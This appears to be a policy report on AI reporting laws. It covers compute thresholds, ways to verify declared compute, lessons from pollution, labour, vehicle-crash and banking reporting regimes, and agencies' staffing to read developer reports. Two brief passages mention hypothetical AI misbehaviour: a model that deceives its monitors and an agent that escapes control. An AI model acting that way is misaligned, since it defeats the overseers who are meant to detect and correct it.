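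A company's own records would be more convincing evidence. Investigators could look for signs that staff shortened a planned training run after legal advice, or changed their counting method in a way that brought the compute total below a threshold. They could also compare the totals a company gave to different authorities, although differences between the EU and Californian definitions could explain some discrepancies.

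### The dispute over the EU's threshold

The EU based its 10^25 threshold on 2023 technology. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. An internal Commission note had listed a threshold review among the priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the figure by early December.

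The number of models above the threshold will keep growing if the threshold stays the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The AI Act targets models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more computation. The same compute figure couldn't also be used to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon. That aim would require lowering the threshold over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

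The Commission can partly correct for an outdated threshold by exempting models above it and designating models below it. A developer seeking an exemption can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model isn't among the most advanced. It can't base its case on its safeguards, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. However, deciding cases one by one will take more staff time as the number of models grows.

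### Compute, capability or company

The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is still that developers can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can test the model's capabilities. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable basis for now. That is reasonable if compute decides only who must send a short notification. It is a much weaker basis for heavier duties, because a wrongly included developer then faces a real burden.

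Capability tests are a more direct measure of what regulators care about than training compute is, but using test results to trigger reporting would reward developers for not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities could emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for regulating companies instead of models covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. This would include a company that runs hundreds of small models together, or one that protects a powerful training method poorly. Legislators also wouldn't have to update the rule as often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

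A spending test has accounting problems too. Officials would have to decide which research counts and how to value computing power that a partner provides cheaply. An efficient developer could also build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion. Covering developers that meet either test seems most sensible, because the compute test would give early notice of large models and the spending test would bring in companies that do risky work with smaller ones.

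### How officials could check a figure

Chip records are useful mainly for setting an upper limit on training compute. At full speed, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 26 days. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 290 days to reach 10^26. Such records could show that a developer didn't have the hardware to cross a threshold, but not that it used its hardware for a particular model.

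Other checks have different blind spots:

| Check | What it can establish | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cluster records | The most computation a company could have done | Cluster reports required by the US order until January 2025; no equivalent in EU or state law |
| Cloud provider reports | How many chips a customer rented and for how long | No routine duty under the EU or state frontier laws |
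| Training logs and technical documents | The inputs for both counting methods | The AI Office can demand documents and fine developers that refuse |
| Access to a model's weights | The exact number of parameters, but not of training tokens | The AI Office can request access; no public example |
| Independent audit | Whether a total matches internal records | No compute audit required; Illinois's audits from 2028 will cover safety frameworks |
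| Estimates from benchmark scores | A rough total | Epoch AI publishes them |

The EU has the strongest official powers, but its officials would still depend largely on the developer's records because evaluating a model's capabilities doesn't reveal exactly how much compute was used to train it.

Regulators could make training compute records harder to falsify by comparing several of them. Suppose an estimate based on the model's design gives 9 × 10^24 operations, but cloud invoices and chip logs imply 1.6 × 10^25. The developer would have to explain the other 7 × 10^24. Failed experiments and safety tests could be a legitimate explanation, but if the developer used those operations to generate private synthetic data for training, the model would be over the EU threshold of 10^25.

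Ball and Ramakrishnan object that auditing compute could burden companies and use up government resources without making anyone safer. This is a good objection to auditing every model, since a 30% error hardly matters when a model is at 40 times the threshold. It is less persuasive for models close to the threshold, where officials could ask for the inputs, calculate the total by both methods, and investigate only if the results disagree.

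In its coming review of the law's definitions, California's Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model or company is covered. The current compute threshold is hard for outsiders to verify because the developer holds most of the evidence.

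## Experiments and statistics from reporting duties in other industries

Nobody has run a controlled study of mandatory AI reporting, and with so few developers, one would be hard to design. But other industries have had reporting duties for decades, and economists have studied whether companies report truthfully and whether they shrink to get below a reporting threshold. Records from road safety and banking give some idea of how often officials use the reports they receive.

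### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking all the required measurements, so some were probably inventing their readings.

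Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. They moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning;
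- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of repeat readings were over it. The auditors also reported a suspicious number of factories as just below the limit.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
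| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system than in the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, since an honest report was likely to lead to punishment mainly for the dirtiest factories. The board usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more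 than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one separately, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks the estimated fall in pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. About 30% of factories submitted no audit in a typical year under both the old and new systems.

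A later trial in the Gujarati city of Surat tested whether a market in pollution permits would cut factories' emissions. According to J-PAL, the factories already had devices that sent officials live pollution readings. Half of them, chosen at random, joined the market, and they cut their emissions by 20–30% compared with the rest. Officials had the same kind of data on both groups, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

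AI audits have a conflict of interest similar to the one in Gujarat. Under the accord signed at the White House in September 2026, AI companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A state could instead choose the auditors and pay them from a fund that developers finance. Random assignment would be harder, because 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat trial and far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

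Repeat measurements could check only some of what AI developers report. An official could rerun a developer's hacking test on the same model, but couldn't remeasure a judgment that catastrophic risk is low. With only five developers, checking 20% of them each year would cover just one, so it would be better to check 20% of each developer's results. If a developer falsified five of 50 test results, rerunning ten at random would have a 69% chance of catching at least one.

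### Companies just below a threshold

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. The company must set up a works council and a safety committee, share profits with staff, and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012, revised 2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the duties cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and reduced French GDP by 3.4% once they included the effect of rigid wages.

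But many of these companies may have been larger than they reported. The 49-employee spike appears in tax returns, where companies state their own size. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each company's size from payroll records, the spike disappeared. The share of companies that understated their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Understating the workforce on a tax return carries no substantial penalty, according to Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, while errors in payroll records can lead to heavy fines.

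The false number also helped companies avoid the law. The share with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once a company *declared* at least 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues had already checked their results against payroll data and reported that they held, so the dispute isn't fully settled. But Askenazy and colleagues found that companies with 50 employees tended to leave out one, those with 51 left out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as innocent error.

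Some companies also stay smaller to avoid disclosure requirements. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, studied private companies that must publish an income statement once they reach a certain size. At least 8% of those near the threshold kept themselves smaller, giving up more than 6% of their assets on average. They seem to have been protecting information from competitors, which AI developers also want to do.

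The American evidence on whether companies stay below regulatory thresholds to avoid stricter rules is mixed. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* examines a threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares, above which companies face stricter rules. Bunching just below it was modest after a 2002 reform and had almost vanished by 2010–2015. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found significant bunching at several thresholds and estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost a typical public company a total of 4.1% of its market value.

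These studies covered thousands of companies, and Garicano and colleagues had about 200,000 in manufacturing alone. Frontier AI has too few developers to plot a similar curve. The French dispute is still useful because it shows that a company may find it cheaper to change the headcount it reports than to change its actual size. Similarly, training a weaker model could lose a developer customers, while choosing a favourable way to count its training compute costs almost nothing. The payroll comparison therefore strengthens the case for checking declared compute totals against cloud invoices and chip logs.

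### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is a June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021). The order covers both driver assistance, which a human must supervise, and automated systems that aim to do all the driving. NHTSA said timely crash notices had been limited before the order and had varied between manufacturers.

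The order relies mainly on facts a company can establish quickly. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* explains that a crash must be reported if the system was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds and the crash had a listed result, such as a death or a trip to hospital. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame, and it can't avoid reporting on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact. California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves much more to the developer's judgment.

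In October 2024, four crash reports filed under the order led NHTSA to open an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas. The crashes happened in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving software was on, and one killed a pedestrian. This probably passes the test for a changed decision, since officials cited the reports as the reason for opening the case. It is also encouraging for AI that only four reports were needed to prompt an investigation.

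The recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023 is weaker evidence. The investigation that led to it began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at emergency scenes. Some of those crashes dated back to 2018, so officials didn't need the new order to start investigating. Later reports may have strengthened the case.

Companies can also leave important facts out of their reports. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its report to NHTSA. It recalled 950 cars the next month to correct this behaviour, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reporting. Reports of crashes on public streets can often be checked against witnesses and video, but the only evidence of an AI incident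 inside a developer's own systems may be the developer's logs.

The data have other faults. A company whose cars automatically transmit data learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so the company that monitors its cars more carefully can look more dangerous. Two companies may report the same crash. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their crash descriptions as confidential. Some reports arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed many of its reports months after the crashes, which Tesla blamed on a problem with its data collection.

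The most serious gap is that the order doesn't collect the total distance driven with each system on. Without it, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone or compare it with the rate for human drivers.

NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2023 version gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and revised the definition of when a system is "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 version came with a policy package that also made it easier to exempt some autonomous vehicles from safety standards (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*). NHTSA then planned a permanent rule because the order was due to expire in April 2026. In spring 2026, the agency was seeking comments on extending and modifying the reporting requirement.

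The ability to amend the order quickly was useful, and AI regulators will need the same ability. But when reported crashes fall after an amendment, the cause could be safer cars or just a narrower duty to report.

### Suspicious activity reports from banks

American financial companies must tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about transactions that look like money laundering or other crimes. They filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, including 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. The two totals cover different periods and probably use different counting methods.

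Investigators mostly search these reports instead of reading them as they arrive. Agencies ran about 64 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025, but a search may find nothing useful. Of the investigations opened that year by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, 88.6% had at least one bank filing linked to the main subject, but only 11.7% *began* with a filing. Most of those began with a suspicious activity report, so such reports prompted about one investigation in ten. For AI reports, the share of investigations that began with a report would be better evidence of whether reports change decisions than the share linked to a report, which would make almost any large database look essential.

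FinCEN's review doesn't give the share of suspicious activity reports that anyone opened. The closest official figure is for the reports companies must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), which summarises a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The true share is probably higher, since agencies now run most searches through their own systems. For suspicious activity reports, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found that a median of about 4% led law enforcement to contact the bank. This figure can also miss some uses, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

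Banks have a good reason to file too many reports: FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, while a bank risks very little by filing an unnecessary report. In a 2011 paper, the economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf" and argued that very high fines can make reports less informative because banks report transactions they don't suspect. A report that flagged every model was useless for the same reason in the earlier worked example. The growing number of filings fits this theory but could also reflect more fraud, so it is only suggestive evidence of defensive filing.

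Even the government has trouble judging the system, because law enforcement gives FinCEN only limited data on how it uses the reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. FinCEN found in its own survey that 91% of users considered the data valuable, but it warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding data needed to evaluate the system.

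A much smaller FinCEN program works faster. In fiscal 2025 it received 392 referrals about stolen money and passed information to its counterparts abroad. Victims had lost $362.6 million. FinCEN's partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million. These reports concerned known thefts and reached people who could stop the money while it was still moving.

A handful of developers are unlikely to send AI agencies millions of reports. Definitions are narrow, so too few reports are a greater danger for now than too many. But the number could grow quickly if a law covered every near miss by an AI agent, particularly if developers used AI to write the reports. Cash transaction reporting shows how an outdated threshold can also lead to too many reports. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have reduced filings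 by at least 90% in each year since 2014.

### Conditions for useful reports

Investigators can search millions of bank reports because companies all fill in the same form. An AI agency with ten reports could read them all, so it needs a common format mainly to compare developers. But models improve so quickly that a fixed list of tests soon no longer shows the differences between them. An agency could keep the same questions and replace the tests, requiring developers to run both the old and new tests for a while so that officials can still follow the trend.

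Reports are more useful when the people who read them have the power to act. Gujarat's board could close a factory, NHTSA can order a recall, and IRS investigators can open a case. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over an AI model. Having few AI developers makes it easier to provide such readers, since one official could follow each company. Publishing reports may also push a reluctant agency to act. J-PAL reports that early results from the Indian state of Maharashtra suggested that publicly rating a factory's pollution made regulators more likely to send it a notice they could enforce in court.

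In both Gujarat and France, researchers discovered false figures by comparing them with a second measurement. AI agencies could do this for test results and computing records. Incidents are harder to check because they are rare and an official can't repeat them. The best substitutes are probably preserved logs, protected whistleblowers and reports from victims. Gujarat's board approved new audit rules in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations. AI agencies would have to introduce checks faster, because a frontier model could be obsolete in much less time.

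A **known comparison rate** is the condition AI reporting is furthest from meeting. Suppose developers report four serious incidents one year and eight the next. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, chance alone would put eight or more of the 12 incidents in the second year about 19% of the time. If agents also ran for three times as many hours in the second year, the rate per hour would have fallen by a third. Developers could report the total hours their agents ran, or the number of tasks they attempted, alongside their incidents. An hour of a new model's work may involve far more actions than an hour of an old one's, so officials would need to compare similar tasks. Even with only a rough total, they would learn more than from a count of incidents alone.

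## Whether agencies can read and use the reports

Gujarat's pollution board and the IRS already employed staff to act on the reports they received, whereas most of the authorities that receive AI reports are still hiring such staff.

To use a report, an agency needs legal power to follow it up, staff who understand it, money and computers to check it, and a secure place to keep it. The agency also has to act before the report goes out of date. Having more of one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, fifty AI researchers would do California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) limited good while it can't test a model or stop a release, and the EU's power to recall a model is useless if none of its staff can tell when to use it.

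### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has a larger specialist staff than any American state. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, Agence Europe reported. That total overstates how many could read a Model Report, because the European Commission says some of the office's six units promote AI instead of regulating it. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units employed 71 people in total when the enforcement powers began. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to those units during 2027, which would increase their staff by more than half.

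The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. When it had just over 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office planned to add 35 by the end of that year. That would have brought the total to about 160, well above the figure Virkkunen gave later. The trade outlet Forkast puts the total at roughly 165, so the office may since have caught up.

The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and, according to Lawfare, can appoint panel members to test a model. This is a sensible way to get rare skills without hiring permanent staff for each one. But when enforcement began, a year after developers' duties took effect, the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

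### California

California's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give the state's Office of Emergency Services two posts and $618,000 a year for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office has 1,914 positions in all. The committee says the money would pay for channels for developers and the public to submit reports, but doesn't mention analysing them.

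The budget gave more to the Department of Justice, with eight posts and $2.2 million to implement the law. The Department of Technology, which has to review the law's definitions, asked for one manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026), the department warned that it would miss its deadline without this help. Its request also gave the wrong deadline, June 2027 instead of 1 January, which officials called a typo.

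All of these posts were for the budget year starting on 1 July 2026, six months after developers' duties began. Because of late amendments to SB 53, the bill's fiscal analysis also omitted the cost to OES, so legislators had no official estimate of what reading the reports would require.

OES sought outside expertise. In April, the nonprofit California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) advertised for a scientist to work full-time at OES for at least a year, ideally starting in May. CCST's *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor’s Office of Emergency Services* (2026) asks for experience developing and training frontier models and offers $190,000 to $220,000. The adviser would help with recent laws on catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents but would remain employed by CCST. The council also planned to place more junior AI fellows at OES and the Department of Technology,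 according to CCST's *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)*. The adviser would have the right skills, but if they stay only a year, they may leave just as they learn what a normal quarterly summary looks like.

The reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of OES that has about 80 staff but has lacked stable leadership. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state fired the centre's commander, Edward Bómbita, in September 2025 after less than a year, and that the job had been vacant for more than two years before he took it. Bómbita said OES's leaders didn't understand cybersecurity well enough to direct the work. He had a grievance, but several current employees anonymously agreed with him, and one called OES "completely out of their depth". OES then advertised the post at $159,504 to $177,660, according to Cal OES's *Cybersecurity Integration Center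 Commander* (2025), so the new science adviser would earn more than the head of the centre.

The main weakness of judging an agency's capacity by headcount is that neither headcount nor budget documents measure whether its leaders can recognise an alarming report. An agency of eighty people whose leaders lack that ability may do worse than an agency of five whose leader has it.

### New York, Washington and Beijing

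New York's original law would have sent developers' reports to the Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Department of Financial Services makes some sense as a replacement. Since 2017, it has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how to handle incident reports, though probably not how to judge a model that deceives its monitors. Its rulemaking power may also let it fix a vague reporting form without waiting for legislators.

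The US Commerce Department has split the work between two offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the 2024 survey, has the legal power and had a budget of about $191 million that year. But it also has to control exports of every other sensitive technology. The department's testing centre, CAISI, has the AI specialists but depends on agreements with developers. In 2024 Congress let CAISI's predecessor spend up to $10 million, which is very little for testing the products of companies that spend billions.

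China's internet regulator has the heaviest workload. It added 497 generative AI services to its list in the first ten months of 2026, which is more than two approvals per working day. It can draw on its provincial branches and on technical bodies such as CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre.

### The UK's testers

The UK government built a strong technical team without requiring developers to report anything. It put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

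The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and published its own evaluation. Kyla Guru of Anthropic cited this work at the California hearing in August, according to the CalMatters transcript. The European Commission had a reporting law that spring but still had no access to the model in early May. Skilled testers whom developers want to work with therefore seem to have been more useful than a legal duty for learning what a particular model can do.

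The British institute can't demand an incident report or a list of computing clusters, so it sees only what developers agree to show it.

### How long the reading would take

A rough estimate can show whether these agencies have enough people. Suppose an analyst reads ten pages an hour and, for each hour of reading, spends three more hours checking claims and questioning the developer. Each page then takes 24 minutes, so an analyst who works 1,600 hours a year can handle 4,000 pages.

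The page counts below are assumptions. The EU row uses ten developers, the middle of the range that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected, and the California rows use six.

| Authority and documents | Pages a year | Analysts needed | Known staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 24 internal-use summaries of 30 pages | 720 | 0.2 | 2 proposed posts at OES |
| California: the summaries, plus 6 frameworks of 60 pages and 24 system cards of 200 | 5,880 | 1.5 | The same 2, plus 8 proposed at the Department of Justice |
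| EU: 30 Model Reports of 300 pages, 10 frameworks of 100, and 30 replies to formal requests of 200 | 16,000 | 4 | 71 in two units |
| China: 600 model filings of 100 pages, each read by a province and by the central regulator | 120,000 | 30 | Shared between the centre and the provinces |

On these numbers, the time needed to read the reports isn't what limits California or the EU's AI Office in Brussels. Even at an hour per page, California would need fewer than four analysts and the AI Office ten.

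Investigating reports takes much more staff time than reading them. If a broader law brought California 40 incident reports a year, and each took five people one week to investigate, the state would need five full-time investigators. Testing models takes even more time. If the AI Office assigned three people to each of 30 new models a year for two months, it would need 15 full-time staff, more than a third of its safety unit as Virkkunen described it.

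Computing adds to the cost. When officials test a model over the internet, it runs on the developer's chips, which is cheap for the agency but lets the developer watch the test. To run the model themselves, officials need its weights and enough chips to hold them in memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fill the memory of 25 80-gigabyte chips. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the chips would cost $625,000, slightly more than California proposed to spend in a year on SB 53 at its Office of Emergency Services.

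AI could do some of this work. At the August hearing, Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI sorts through billions of events a day for the company, leaving only a few cases for the 12 to 14 people in its operations centre. An agency could have a model compare each quarterly summary with the last one and list the changes. But the agency would have to avoid sending one developer's secrets to another developer's servers, or relying on a company's own model to assess that company's report.

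### Secrets and changing jobs

An agency won't get the most valuable reports if developers don't trust it to keep them secret. California's portal is in a cybersecurity centre, which should help protect the reports from outside attackers. That offers less protection against leaks by employees who leave, and the centre's employees told CalMatters that most of their jobs pay several times more in the private sector.

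Many of the people who understand frontier AI regulation have already changed jobs. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, which advises California on implementing SB 53, lists its contributors' new employers. Michael Chen went to OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had proposed a national registry of AI models in 2023, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had argued for regulating companies instead of models, went to OpenAI. Of the developers' witnesses at the August hearing, Guru had worked at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and OpenAI's John Lindsay had spent most of a decade defending the UK government's networks.

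Chen's move is one of the better signs for California, because OES now employs someone who has already worked through the law's practical problems. Former company staff can be just as useful, since they know which questions a developer would rather avoid. But an official who hopes to join a developer may go easy on it, or may bring it knowledge of its rivals. The science adviser's contract raises this problem because it may let the adviser keep a closer tie to a current institution. OES should at least bar anyone with such a tie to a developer from seeing summaries filed by its competitors.

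The AI Office faces the same problem with its 60 outside experts, though it doesn't need to show all of them everything.

### From receipt to decision

California's centre has been slow with its own paperwork. Legislators asked for an account of its spending by 1 February 2025, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025) came with a letter dated 7 August, and most of its data ended in June 2024. Cal OES also had three heads within about a year, one of them acting. The centre's procedures for handling AI reports, still unfinished in August 2026, are better evidence of its readiness than any headcount.

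That month, Governor Newsom announced a cyber defence program that gave the centre another job. The announcement, the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), doesn't mention extra posts. The centre was also trying to reach the state's more than 1,300 water districts, and the Trump administration had proposed cutting the budget of CISA, one of the centre's main partners, by about 30%. Under these pressures, the centre could easily put off reading a confidential summary that describes no emergency.

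The AI Office looks better prepared. European Commission officials wrote that they had built the structures and skills they needed before August 2026, and their first formal requests followed within weeks. The office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on others' models. According to Uuk, it briefed national governments on the state of AI technology in November, two days after briefing the Act's advisory forum.

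The Commerce Department was faster than either in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models soon after a warning reached senior officials. It could act quickly because it had a strong legal power and few procedural steps to follow. The order isn't evidence that its staff had analysed the warning well. Officials then spent weeks negotiating over safeguards, which a better-prepared agency might have done before issuing the order.

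### Whether duties or capacity should come first

Some people argue that governments should build expertise before they demand reports. Britain's experience supports this, since its institute learned about frontier models without a reporting law. California's experience also supports it, since the duties there began before the state had written its procedures or budgeted for staff to read the reports.

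The opposing argument is that agencies rarely get money for work that no law requires. The California budget is good evidence, since officials justified all 11 proposed posts at the three departments by citing SB 53. CCST also set up its residency program to help implement the state's new AI safety laws. In Brussels, the Commission advertised more posts as its enforcement duties grew. None of this proves the laws caused the hiring, because alarm about AI was rising at the same time.

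Expertise is also of limited use without reports. California's cybersecurity centre had analysts, but they often didn't know what had happened. The centre told legislators that, because it relied on voluntary reporting, it mostly reacted to attacks and struggled to estimate their scale.

The evidence for the demand argument is strongest for the claim that duties create posts, and weakest for the claim that they create enough posts soon enough. Two posts at OES are a response to SB 53, but a small and late one. The British evidence covers only the testing of models that developers were willing to share, so it doesn't show that a skilled agency would learn of a stolen model or an escaped agent.

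It is probably best to pass the reporting duties and the provision for staff to read the reports together, and to phase them in. A few people can read short notifications or registration forms, and the agency can use these to work out how many people to hire. Detailed reports can start once those people are in place, and the law can require the agency to publish how many posts it has filled. The EU came fairly close to this by giving its AI Office a year between the first duties and the first fines.

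New York had nine months between its final law and the start date, and Illinois had six. On the standard schedule, large developers must send both states their first internal-use summaries by about April 2027, and each state will need someone who can tell whether a summary leaves out something important.
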